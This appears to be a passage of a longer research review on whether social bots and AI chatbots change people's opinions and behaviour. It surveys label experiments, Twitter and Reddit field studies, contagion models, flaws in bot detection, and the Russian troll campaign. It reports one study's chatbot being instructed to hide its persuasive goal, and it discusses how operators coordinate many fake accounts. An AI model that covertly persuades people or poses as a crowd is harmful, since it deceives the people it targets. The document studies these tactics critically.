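People often say that they think less of AI sources. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated identical comments containing faulty arguments more favourably overall when they were labelled as human-written. This doesn't show that labels protect people, who may rate a writer lower and still change their opinions just as much. Recognising an AI source does not always lower ratings, either. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), every dialogue came from an AI system, and people who recognised this found the content about as credible as people who thought humans had written it (average ratings of 4.11 and 4.18).

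Labels may also mislead people about content without one. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims that came with them. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled ones. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it only described how the image was made.

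Knowing a bot's persuasive goal appears to protect people more than knowing that it is a bot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw its instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

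The AI label could hardly have made a difference in this experiment, because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, realised they were talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore do not claim that labels are useless in feeds, where users may not know who wrote a post. The result on intent is more informative, though even people who had read the bot's instructions shifted their views half as much as the rest.

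Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The operator of a covert bot has a strong incentive to ignore that rule and would be even less willing to publish the bot's instructions. The people it targets would therefore have to work out for themselves whether it is a bot and what its operator wants.

These label experiments also test a single message or a single speaker, so none of them shows whether exposure weakens a fake crowd more than a lone bot. A good argument can still persuade people who learn that a bot made it, because they can check the reasons for themselves. Exposure should do more to reduce a fake crowd's influence, since 300 posts from one program are no evidence that 300 residents agree.

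## Do bots change behaviour when researchers test them at random?

A bot can win followers or pass for a person without changing what anyone does. To test whether bots can change behaviour, several research groups have run accounts on Twitter or Reddit and tracked what real users did afterwards. All but one of the main experiments assigned users at random. Most of the effects were small, and a few were the opposite of what the messages encouraged.

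### Following an account

People are much more likely to follow a bot that seems to share their politics. *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with eight bots that looked like ordinary people. Four posed as Democrats and four as Republicans, and half of the eight advertised their party more strongly than the rest. The researchers had a randomly chosen bot follow each of 842 Twitter users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News.

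Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot from their own party as one from the other party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5), which implies follow-back rates of roughly 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans showed the same preference. How strongly the bot advertised its party made no clear difference.

Mosleh and colleagues measured whether people actually followed the bots back, which is better evidence that shared politics matters than Wischnewski's experiments, where people only said whom they would follow. An operator can easily use shared politics, because making a bot look partisan takes little more than a profile and some retweets. But the study measured only the follow-back, so nobody knows whether the new contacts paid any attention to what the bots posted.

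Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models*, tested whether bots could get people to follow news outlets. For two weeks in early 2023, 28 bots replied to Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. Each reply opened with a remark about the user's tweet, such as "He's the best player in the league", written by GPT-2, an early language model. The reply then linked to a reliable news outlet's pages on the topic and encouraged the user to follow the outlet. The researchers randomly assigned 28,457 users to get replies from female-looking bots, replies from male-looking bots, or no replies, as a control.

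The replies had very little effect. When the researchers compared everyone assigned to a bot with the control group, they found that the bot group liked slightly more news posts but did not follow significantly more news accounts. They found no change in how often people retweeted news, posted about politics or liked political posts.

During the two weeks, more than a third of the users posted nothing that could have triggered a reply, so Askari and colleagues also analysed separately those who had received one. These users followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group. But this comparison is weaker, because people who tweet a lot are more likely to get a reply. The researchers adjusted for account size and activity, but this may not remove every difference. They also had complete lists of followed accounts for only 11,254 users because Twitter's data service had returned inconsistent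 results.

In the same analysis, users who got replies from female-looking bots liked more news posts, but only by about 0.04 standard deviations. The increase appeared only among people who had already been tweeting about politics, although the researchers had hoped to reach people who ignored politics. The bots sent 28,211 replies and received 241 responses.

Askari and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might have had a larger effect. A newer bot did shift participants' beliefs in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, but those participants had signed up for a study, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from the model.

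### Spreading a hashtag

Ten accounts run by one operator may achieve more than one account posting ten times, depending on how behaviour spreads. In simple contagion, every exposure has the same independent chance of passing on the behaviour, as with a virus. In complex contagion, people adopt a behaviour only after seeing it from several different sources, so repetition by one source adds little.

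*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) tested whether simple or complex contagion better describes the way people share hashtags. In simple contagion, each exposure has an independent chance of leading someone to share, while in complex contagion, exposure from several sources has an added effect. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 Twitter bots that claimed to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Whenever a user followed one bot, the others tried to get that user to follow them too. By November 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several bots.

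Over the next two and a half weeks, the bots promoted eight hashtags. Each bot posted two tweets written by the students, retweeted the other bots and some outside users, and favourited every tweet with the hashtag. The researchers recorded who retweeted this material and how many bots had exposed them to it beforehand.

Under simple contagion, the chance that someone shares a hashtag after seeing it *k* times is

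1 − (1 − ρ)^k

where ρ is the chance that a single exposure works. The formula takes the chance that all *k* exposures fail and subtracts it from one. Under complex contagion, Mønsted and colleagues use an S-shaped curve that depends on *n*, the number of different accounts the person has seen using the hashtag:

L + (H − L) / (1 + e^(−w(n − T)))

L is the chance of sharing with very few sources, and H is the chance with very many. The threshold T is the number of sources at which the chance is halfway between L and H, and w sets how steeply the chance rises around T.

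Suppose a resident in the rent-cap example sees a new hashtag against the cap. The table uses invented values of 1.4% for ρ, 1% for L, 21% for H, 3 for T and 2 for w.

| What the resident sees | Chance of sharing, simple contagion | Chance of sharing, complex contagion |
|---|---|---|
| One post from one account | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| One post from each of two accounts | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| One post from each of three accounts | 4.1% | 11.0% |
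| Three posts from one account | 4.1% | 1.4% |

The landlords' operator could use a single account and post more often if contagion is simple. Extra posts from one account have no effect under complex contagion, where a third account raises the chance of adoption far more than the second did.

People also miss most of what appears in their feeds, and the researchers allow for this in both models. In one example, they assume a user has a 20% chance of seeing any given tweet. If three bots each post once, someone who follows all three has only a 0.8% chance of seeing all three posts. With ten bots, the chance of seeing at least three posts rises to about 32%. An operator would therefore need many more accounts than the threshold alone suggests.

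The complex model fitted the data better at every probability of seeing a tweet that the researchers assumed. It has more adjustable parameters, which usually improves fit, but it still did much better on a score that penalises extra parameters.

However, Mønsted and colleagues' experiment is the only one that did not assign exposure at random. They used bots to introduce hashtags that nobody had posted before, which ruled out some common confounders, such as friends sharing a hashtag because they have the same interests. But users who followed several bots had accepted several strangers, and such people may retweet more of everything, which would also make sharing rise with the number of sources. A stronger test would randomly expose some followers to one bot and others to three.

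*Complex Contagions* (2017), a research review, cites the experiment as showing that bots can start the use of new hashtags. That claim seems safe, since the hashtags did not exist until the bots posted them. Emilio Ferrara, one of the experiment's researchers, went further in *Twitter Bots for Good* (2017), a USC Viterbi news article, suggesting that many synchronised bots would be more effective than one broadcaster with many followers. The researchers never compared their bots with such a broadcaster, so his suggestion is an inference from the model.

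The hashtags were also easy to share. They promoted push-ups, Thanksgiving and photos of celebrities' faces on turkeys, among other things. The closest to disinformation was a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. One hashtag encouraged people to get a flu shot, but the researchers counted retweets and did not measure whether anyone got vaccinated.

### Changing what people post

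Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tried to change a habit that people probably cared about more. In August and September 2015 he looked for white men on Twitter who had just directed a racist slur for black people at another user and who regularly used offensive language. He found 242. He randomly left 51 of them alone and sent each of the others one message from an account he controlled, reminding the man that such language hurts real people. (The accounts are the hand-run "bots" that Gorwa and Guilbeault objected to.)

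The accounts differed in apparent race and number of followers. Their cartoon avatars had the same face and clothes but either white or black skin, with names to match. Some accounts had at most ten followers, while others had 500 to 550, most of whom Munger had bought. They all sent the same message, so this is one of the few experiments that vary only the bot's profile.

Only the white accounts with many followers significantly reduced the use of the slur. Over the first week, the 50 men they rebuked used it an average of 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, or about two fewer times per man over the week. The average reduction was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month. Munger estimates that these men used the slur 186 fewer times in total in the first month. After two months he could no longer detect any effect.

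The result suggests that a fake identity and fake popularity can make a message more effective. But Munger compared each group with the control group, and finding one significant reduction and three smaller, insignificant ones doesn't prove that the four kinds of account had different effects. With about 50 men in each group, chance could explain some of the differences.

Men who showed their real name or photo didn't reduce their use of the slur at all, although Munger had expected them to respond best. Those rebuked by a black account with few followers used it more, by 0.28 times a day in the first week. That increase is hard to interpret, because only 84 men showed their name or photo and they were spread over five groups. But about 30% of all the men who got a rebuke answered it, some with more abuse, so a rebuke can plausibly provoke people. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm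 Mitigation* (2023), a review of research on replies that rebut hateful posts, found that such replies reduced hate in some studies and increased it in others.

Praise did not work much better than rebukes. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* found that awards on Reddit started private conversations but did not make people more active. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave awards worth a dollar to fairly inexperienced users for posts and comments on uncontroversial topics. Half the awards came from an account that looked human and half from one that introduced itself as a bot. The message with each award praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery. With a control group that received nothing, there were nine groups and 2,442 cases.

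Users who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than users who received nothing, and their posts had a less positive tone. The researchers had expected bots to do relatively well with the lottery, because people tend to see machines as impartial. When a human-looking account praised someone's moral integrity, that person's later contributions got more votes. People were also more likely to reply privately to the human-looking account than to the bot, especially if the message had praised them.

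The evidence that the lottery backfired is weak. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 looks significant even when there is no real effect. They had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected results after finding so few effects. They note that the increase in votes for users praised for their morals is not significant under a stricter test. An earlier Reddit experiment, with anonymous awards and a sample three times as large, found that awards encouraged people to contribute. Reddit has since changed its award system, so awards may mean less to users than they used to.

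### Changing political opinions

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed people's opinions before and after they followed a bot. In October 2017 they recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Participants knew it was a bot but not what it would post.

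About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. To check whether they were paying attention, the researchers asked them weekly questions about the tweets, including which animal had appeared in a picture that the bot posted and later deleted.

Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer were 0.12 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations, more conservative than those who did not. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. On average, a month of posts from the other side did not persuade either group.

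Bail and colleagues also estimate that Republicans who answered every question about the tweets became 0.60 points more conservative. The size of this estimate is largely a product of the method, so it is weak evidence that closer reading led to a much stronger backlash. The calculation attributes the average shift among everyone who got the offer to only the 53 Republicans who answered every question. It therefore assumes that the offer had no effect on anyone else, including people who followed the bot and answered only some of the questions. The 0.12 estimate is safer because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

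The experiment also can't show why Republicans' views shifted. They may have reacted against the opposing arguments, but also to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the liberal bot retweeting more women and members of ethnic minorities. Bail and colleagues suggest that hostility to elites could also have contributed, because the bots retweeted only prominent people and organisations.

Real campaigns often work differently from Bail's experiment. The Russian trolls of 2016 mainly reached strong Republicans, who already agreed with much of what they posted. Bail's experiment paid people $11 to keep reading bots that posted views they rejected, whereas most Twitter users who meet unwelcome views can unfollow the account without losing money. We therefore can't infer much from the backfire about how bots affect people who already agree with them.

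### Small acts and lasting changes

The bots were most successful at getting people to do things that take one click, such as following back an account or retweeting a hashtag. They had much less effect on what people wrote. Munger's rebukes were the exception, but their effect wore off.

An account's apparent identity often mattered more than what it did. Users preferred to follow accounts from their own party and to answer accounts that looked human. The only rebukes that clearly worked came from accounts that looked white and popular. These traits are easy to fake, so an operator who learns which identity a group responds to could give it to any number of bots.

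Most of the experiments were too short to show whether an effect lasts. The Reddit researchers looked at the 12 hours after an award, Askari and colleagues took their final measurements a week after the last reply, and Bail and colleagues ran their last survey at the end of the month. Only Munger followed people long enough to see the effect disappear. A campaign could keep sending messages, but none of these experiments shows whether repeated rebukes would have kept the effect going or merely annoyed people.

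The backfire among Republicans is the most credible of the three. Bail and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that conservatives would be more likely than liberals to react this way, and they tested this on several hundred Republicans. The increases in slurs after a rebuke and the drop in posting after a lottery award were unexpected results in small groups, so researchers should test them again before treating them as established effects.

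### Why nobody tests harmful campaigns

The bots in these experiments were all fairly harmless. They promoted news and flu shots, discouraged abuse, praised people or showed them the views of well-known politicians. Researchers have not run a comparable experiment with bots that frighten people away from vaccines or polling stations, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one.

Even mild experiments raise ethical problems. Munger neither asked for consent nor told the men about the experiment afterwards, because doing so would have given his personal details to people who had harassed strangers. Mosleh and colleagues also had permission to proceed without consent. The Reddit researchers thought their sample might be too small but decided that collecting more data would be hard to justify, since the awards did not seem to benefit anyone. Attitudes have hardened further since University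 of Zurich researchers covertly experimented with AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts the objections to that experiment's invented identities and profiling without consent.

Platforms also interfere with these experiments. Mosleh and colleagues planned to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter stopped their bots from following anyone new after two days, so they had only 842. Reddit "shadow banned" two of the human-looking award accounts, hiding their activity without notifying them. Askari and colleagues warn that changes to Twitter's data access after Elon Musk bought the company may have made experiments like theirs impossible. Unlike manipulators, who can buy more accounts when they lose some, researchers usually have to stop or settle for a smaller sample.

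The differences between researchers' bots and real campaigns could distort the evidence in either direction. Real operators can use lies and anger, choose the most receptive audience and continue for years, so they may achieve more than a polite bot does in two weeks. But researchers often guarantee more attention than a real campaign could expect. Bail and colleagues paid people to read the posts, and Munger wrote personally to each man within a day of his offence.

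Researchers have safer ways to run such tests. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (Grüning, Kamin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experience of 31 researchers, who discussed browser extensions that alter the feeds of consenting users and simulated platforms where people can meet invented accounts. Extensions work in a person's real feed, but they are expensive and attract an unusual group of volunteers. Researchers can try riskier material on a simulated platform, but participants know the site is not real, and their friends are not on it.

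Grüning and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 years of research on online safety that found only 2% of studies were field experiments. Platforms could do much better, since they can randomly change what millions of people see and record what those people do next. They run such tests all the time, but mostly in private, and publish only some of the results.

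## Do bots spread content and moods to real users?

Researchers can't ethically release hostile bots, but they can observe the accounts that already take part in an election or a protest. These studies cover millions of people and the topics that real manipulators care about. However, the researchers don't randomly assign users to encounter bots, and they have to work out which accounts are bots.

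Such a study usually starts with a keyword search, such as one for all tweets with certain hashtags. The researchers then run the accounts that posted them through a bot detector. The best known is Botometer (originally BotOrNot), which Indiana University researchers trained on accounts already labelled as human or bot. It scores each account on more than a thousand features, such as how often the account posts and what share of its posts are retweets. Researchers choose a threshold, often the midpoint of the scale, and call every account above it a bot. They can then trace who retweeted or replied to whom.

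### Sharing what bots post

Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, collected 20.7 million tweets by nearly 2.8 million users from the weeks before the election. They estimated that about 400,000 of these users were bots and that they posted about a fifth of the tweets. People retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other people, but they replied to other people roughly ten times as often as to bots.

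The figure of 400,000 is less reliable than it looks. Twitter limited how many accounts the researchers could check, so they scored only the 50,000 most active, about 2% of the total, and found 7,183 likely bots. They then assumed that bots were about as common among the remaining accounts. But bots tend to post more than people do, so they were probably rarer among users who tweeted about the election only once or twice.

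*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017), a study by some of Botometer's developers, tracked 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites between May 2016 and March 2017. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such links, only 6% looked like bots, but these posted 31% of the tweets. Among the most active sharers, 33% looked like bots.

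Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared. They also tried to get the attention of popular users. For example, one account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted links from bots as much as links from other people. The more bots shared an article, the more people shared it, and human sharing rose faster than bot sharing.

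We would expect this pattern if bots made articles popular, but it could also arise because sensational headlines attract both bots and people. The early timing is only weak evidence of bot influence, because a website that automatically tweets its own articles will always be among the first to share them, whether or not anyone notices. Shao and colleagues also removed accounts from a map of the retweets to see how much of the sharing depended on them. Removing the most influential accounts, few of which were bots, had the largest effect. Removing the most bot-like accounts also eliminated most of the articles. But this analysis assumes that people who got an article from a removed account would not have found it elsewhere.

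Other researchers found a smaller role for bots. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories on Twitter. False stories spread further and faster than true ones, even with likely bots removed. Bots had sped up both kinds about equally, so the researchers concluded that people caused the difference.

Bots may still have affected how far the stories spread. If bots gave every story the same boost, removing them would leave the gap between true and false stories unchanged. Shao and colleagues also point out that the analysis did not count bots that reshared links first posted by people, which is one of the main ways bots amplify an article.

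In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) studied the yellow vest protests in France and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. Verified accounts, which at the time belonged mostly to public figures and organisations such as news outlets, were much more visible than bots. Bots still attracted more attention than ordinary people did.

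### Bots and the mood of a debate

De Domenico had already studied the Catalan referendum with Stella and Ferrara, who were more worried about bots. Their 2018 paper, *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, analysed about 3.6 million tweets and classified nearly one in three users as bots. People were on average 1.8 times as central in the network as bots, but the bots directed much of their activity at well-connected people. They sent supporters of independence some inflammatory material, including a cluster of hashtags around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") that only bots used.

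People's own tweets turned sharply more negative on the day of the vote, but police violence that day is a more obvious explanation than bots. Stella and colleagues also had human coders read 2,413 tweets and found that the bots mainly repeated news headlines from prominent accounts. The bots probably increased the amount of angry material in people's feeds, but the study did not measure whether they made anyone angrier.

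In tweets about COVID-19 from early 2020, bots mostly amplified emotions that people had already expressed, according to Shi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*. Anger passed from bots to people in discussions of the outbreak in the United States, but sadness did not. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* reports that a few bots produced a disproportionate share of the tweets and that bots spread lower-quality news than people did but used less toxic language.

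### Arguing with a bot about climate protests

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, came closer to measuring how bots affect individuals. They collected 201,010 tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, from three weeks in late 2019. Among the people who posted these tweets, they identified 303 who had replied to or quoted a bot. They matched this group with 184 people who had not done so in that period but had similar profiles, based on measures such as number of posts, followers and likes.

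They then compared how much each group changed between the 30 days before the encounter and the 30 days after it. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for people's fixed traits, as Eady and colleagues' repeated surveys did.

After people met a bot of any type, their tweets were more negative than the matched group's. The change in tone was largest among people who had been neutral about the protests. It was smaller among supporters, and opponents' tone did not change.

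People tweeted more after meeting a bot that Botometer classed as "astroturf", and less after meeting other kinds, such as spam bots or fake followers. Li and colleagues estimate that about two encounters produced one extra tweet.

The bots seem to have made people's tone more negative without changing their support for the movement. About 7% of those who met a bot switched sides, compared with 6% of the matched group, and 9% became more neutral, compared with 10% of the matched group.

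Even the change in tone may not have been caused by the bots. Li and colleagues counted people as exposed only if they had chosen to answer or quote a bot. People who do this may already be getting into an argument, and arguing with a human could sour their tone just as much. Comparing them with people who had answered a human account on the same day would have been more informative.

The method is also valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the bots. Li and colleagues tested whether the two groups' sentiment had followed similar trends beforehand. The difference in trends was not significant, but it was close to the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.076).

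The "astroturf" result is also hard to interpret because the label covers more than political bots. Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media*, explain that it also includes accounts in "follow trains" that systematically delete content. Users in a follow train agree to follow one another to gain followers, and many of them could be real partisans. Arguing with a real partisan would presumably make people post more too.

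Li and colleagues also tested whether bots or people moved first in four bursts of activity. In three of them, the number of bot tweets helped predict the number of human tweets about half an hour later. The results for mood depended on the method. An earlier version of the paper, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), found that bots' sentiment predicted people's in three of the four bursts. The published version, which used another statistical model and took account of news coverage, found that people's sentiment predicted bots' in three bursts and the reverse in only one. Because the direction changed with the method, the data are weak evidence about who influenced whom.

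In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, the same team later studied people who tweeted about Black Lives Matter at the height of the protests in June 2020 (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026). The retweet links among people who had more contact with bots had become sparser by September than those among people who had less. This association was mainly among the movement's supporters.

The researchers suggest that bots weaken a movement by making communication between people less rewarding, whatever the bots post. But they counted links to bots and didn't test different kinds of bot content, so the study can't show that content was unimportant. Bots may also have gathered around the most popular hashtags, where people who barely knew each other talked for a weekend and would have lost interest even without bots.

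### Three studies of genetically modified food

*Examining the Effects of Social Media Bots on Online Discussions* (Heo, 2025) combines an observational study with experiments. The observational study covered 1.4 million tweets about genetically modified food, posted by 2,400 accounts between 2009 and 2019. GPT-4 classified about three-quarters of these accounts as bots. Most of the main topics in the bots' tweets consisted of near-identical advertisements for snack bars without genetically modified ingredients.

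Heo tested whether the emotions in bots' tweets one month helped predict those in people's tweets the next month, after accounting for what people had already been posting. Disgust in bots' tweets helped predict disgust in people's, and the reverse was also true. Anger in people's tweets helped predict anger in bots', but not the reverse, and fear had no predictive effect in either direction. Bots' use of party-political words also predicted people's use of them, though a follow-up analysis did not confirm this.

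This kind of prediction, known as Granger causality, does not necessarily show causation. If bots respond to a food scandal in May and most people respond in June, the bots will seem to have influenced the people. Monthly averages are also a coarse measure of conversations that often last a few hours.

The experiments tested whether the source of a tweet mattered. Heo took five tweets from a human account and five from a bot, and had GPT-4 imitate each set. The first participants were 3,125 imaginary people played by another language model, Llama 3. They moved more towards the view in the human's tweets than the view in the bot's.

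Heo then repeated the experiment with 1,428 real people, and the difference disappeared. 21% moved towards the view in the tweets, 5% moved away from it and 74% did not change. These shares were practically the same for all four sets of tweets. Because everyone saw tweets, the experiment can't show how many of the 21% would have changed their answer anyway. But it suggests that a bot's tweets are about as persuasive as a person's when readers don't know the source. The real participants also changed their views much less than the imaginary ones, so the language model was a poor substitute for them.

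### How many of the bots are bots?

All the observational results depend on the detector. The studies disagree widely about how common bots are.

| Study | Discussion | Accounts labelled as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Links to unreliable websites, 2016–17 | 6% |
| Bessi and Ferrara | US election, 2016 | 15% |
| Stella and colleagues | Catalan referendum, 2017 | Nearly 33% |
| Li and colleagues | Extinction Rebellion, 2019 | 48% |
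| Li and colleagues | Core of the Black Lives Matter network, 2020 | 55% |
| Heo | Genetically modified food, 2009–19 | About 75% |

Some discussions surely attract more bots than others, but the researchers also used different detectors, thresholds and samples. Sometimes it is unclear what they counted. For example, Weng and Lin (2022) report in *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* that 29% of the accounts in a set of COVID-19 tweets from May 2021 were bots. But their figures for bots, humans and unscored accounts add up to exactly the number of tweets, so they seem to have counted each account once for every tweet it posted.

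A more general problem is that even a good detector produces many false positives, humans mistaken for bots, when bots are rare. In tests, the detector that Stella and colleagues used caught 99% of bots but also mistook 12% of humans for bots. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical discussion with 10,000 accounts.

| Real bots | Bots caught | Humans mislabelled | Share labelled as bots | Share of labelled accounts that are bots |
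|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 12% | 0% |
| 500 (5%) | 495 | 1,140 | 16% | 30% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,980 | 960 | 29% | 67% |

When there are 500 real bots, the detector labels more than 1,500 accounts as bots, and seven in ten of those accounts are people. In the tests, 92% of the accounts it labelled as bots were bots. But these figures imply that about 58% of the test accounts were bots, which is probably far more than in most real discussions.

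Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. With the same rates as above, if the detector labels a third of the accounts in a discussion as bots, about a quarter really are bots. But if the detector mistook 30% of humans for bots instead of 12%, the true share would be only about 5%. The correction is therefore reliable only if the detector works as well in a new discussion as it did in the tests.

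Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested this assumption in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*. Over three months, they repeatedly ran Botometer on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially for German-language accounts. They also varied over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one week and as a human the next, and using strict thresholds did not solve the problem.

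In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and did not find a single bot. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people and showed no sign of automation. They concluded that such studies had investigated Botometer's mistakes rather than social bots.

If they are right, the estimates of bots' influence are even less reliable than the estimates of their number. Suppose a retired resident in the rent-cap example retweets 50 posts a day and the detector labels him as a bot. When his neighbours share his posts, researchers will count this as a bot influencing people. The finding that people retweet bots as much as they retweet humans would also be unsurprising if many of the "bots" were human.

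Botometer's developers agree that it makes mistakes, but they object to treating its score as proof that an account is or isn't a bot. Shao and colleagues wrote that people and bots can't be sharply divided, because many people automate some of their posts. They repeated their analysis with other score thresholds and reached the same conclusions. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer advise researchers to compare the scores of whole groups where possible instead of counting the accounts above a threshold. They also recommend a separate score, which ignores language, for accounts that don't post in English.

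This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help studies that have to decide whether a particular person encountered a bot. In the Extinction Rebellion study, Li and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by calling an account a bot only if Botometer and at least one of their own classifiers agreed. They also repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds. These checks help if the errors are random, but they help less if every classifier consistently misclassifies very active campaigners, who are common in protest movements, as bots.

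Gallwitz and Kreil's method also has limits, since a person who inspects an account can miss a well-made bot. When Heo had three experts classify 52 accounts, pairs of them agreed only 70% of the time on average. Heo also judged 100 accounts by hand and compared the results with the detectors' labels. On a measure where 1 is a perfect score, the GPT-4 method in the dissertation scored 0.43 and Botometer 0.32. Because experts and detectors disagree so much, nobody can be sure how many of the accounts were bots. The critics have still shown that the large estimates need much better evidence.

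### Detection since 2023

Researchers can no longer get much of the data these methods need. The Extinction Rebellion and Black Lives Matter studies both relied on a free service that gave academics access to Twitter's full archive. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Botometer stopped scoring new accounts. This is partly why a paper on bots published in 2026 used tweets from June 2020.

Language models have made the remaining methods less reliable. Older detectors look partly for repetitive text and unnatural posting patterns, but a language model can write a different post for every account. Yang and Menczer found the fox8 network mainly because some of its accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals to answer. More careful operators would filter these out.

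Detectors may therefore miss more bots than they used to, and researchers would count those bots as people. If the undetected bots repeated other bots' messages, a study would seem to show the messages spreading from bots to the public when they were spreading only among bots.

Platforms can find bots more easily than researchers can, because they see where users log in from and what software they use. EU law now requires large platforms to give researchers access to data for studying risks such as disinformation. To identify bots, researchers would need some of these technical records as well as public posts, or at least a reliable label for each account. Platforms have little reason to reveal how many of their users are bots.

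## Did real campaigns change opinions or votes?

Researchers don't need an unreliable bot detector if a platform has already identified a campaign's accounts. Twitter did this for the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans, and shared lists of the accounts from 2018. Two research groups linked these lists to surveys of American Twitter users and found no sign that the accounts had changed people's politics. Two groups of economists instead used betting odds and tweet counts, and thought trolls or bots might have affected the 2016 votes. The surveys are better evidence, although they were too small to rule out an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

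### The Russian campaign

The agency began its work on the United States in about 2014. By July 2016 it had more than 80 employees on the project, working 12-hour shifts. According to Almond and colleagues, who draw on a US indictment and a Senate report, the agency used invented American identities to stir up racial conflict, allege voter fraud, discourage minorities from voting and organise rallies. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the agency wanted to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton. Twitter's first data release, in October 2018, contained 2.9 million English-language tweets from 3,841 accounts.

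None of the studies of the campaign separates the agency's automated accounts from those run by its staff, so they can't show whether its bots did better or worse than its trolls.

### Contact with the trolls in late 2017

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) reused the October and November 2017 surveys from the experiment in which Democrats and Republicans were paid to follow a bot from the other side. Twitter later gave the researchers its list of 4,256 agency accounts, and they checked which of 1,239 participants had come into contact with one. They adjusted for whether participants had been offered payment to follow a bot.

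Contact could be direct, such as liking or retweeting a troll's tweet, or indirect, such as following a troll or somebody who mentioned one. Some 19% of participants had contact of either kind, and 11% had direct contact.

Contact with a troll had no significant association with any of the six outcomes the researchers tested. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party and how unhappy they would be to have one of its supporters as an in-law, friend or colleague. They also placed themselves between liberal and conservative and answered ten political questions. The last two outcomes, which came from Twitter, were how many political accounts participants followed and what share of those accounts belonged to their own side.

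This result compares only 44 people who first met a troll between the surveys with 1,106 who did not meet one. Bail and colleagues left out everyone who had met a troll before the first survey, because their opinions might already have changed. In a simple comparison of two groups of these sizes, the 95% margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so the main test could have missed a fairly large effect.

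A second test covered more people over a longer period. At various times between February 2016 and April 2018, the survey company had asked participants to place themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Over that period, 213 people had their first contact with a troll, and 67 of them had three or more contacts. Bail and colleagues again found no significant effect, and the estimates leaned slightly towards less polarisation. But a person can become angrier about immigration or trust Clinton less and still tick "conservative" both times, so this scale would miss many of the changes that the agency wanted.

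The timing of the main surveys is also a problem, because they took place a year after the election. Twitter had suspended many of the agency's accounts early in 2017, and the number active on a normal day had fallen from about 300 to 100. The remaining accounts may have been unusually effective. Three-quarters of the troll accounts that participants encountered dated from before the suspensions, and these had large followings. Still, the surveys don't measure what the agency achieved at full strength during a presidential campaign. They also left out independents, who may be easier to persuade than party supporters.

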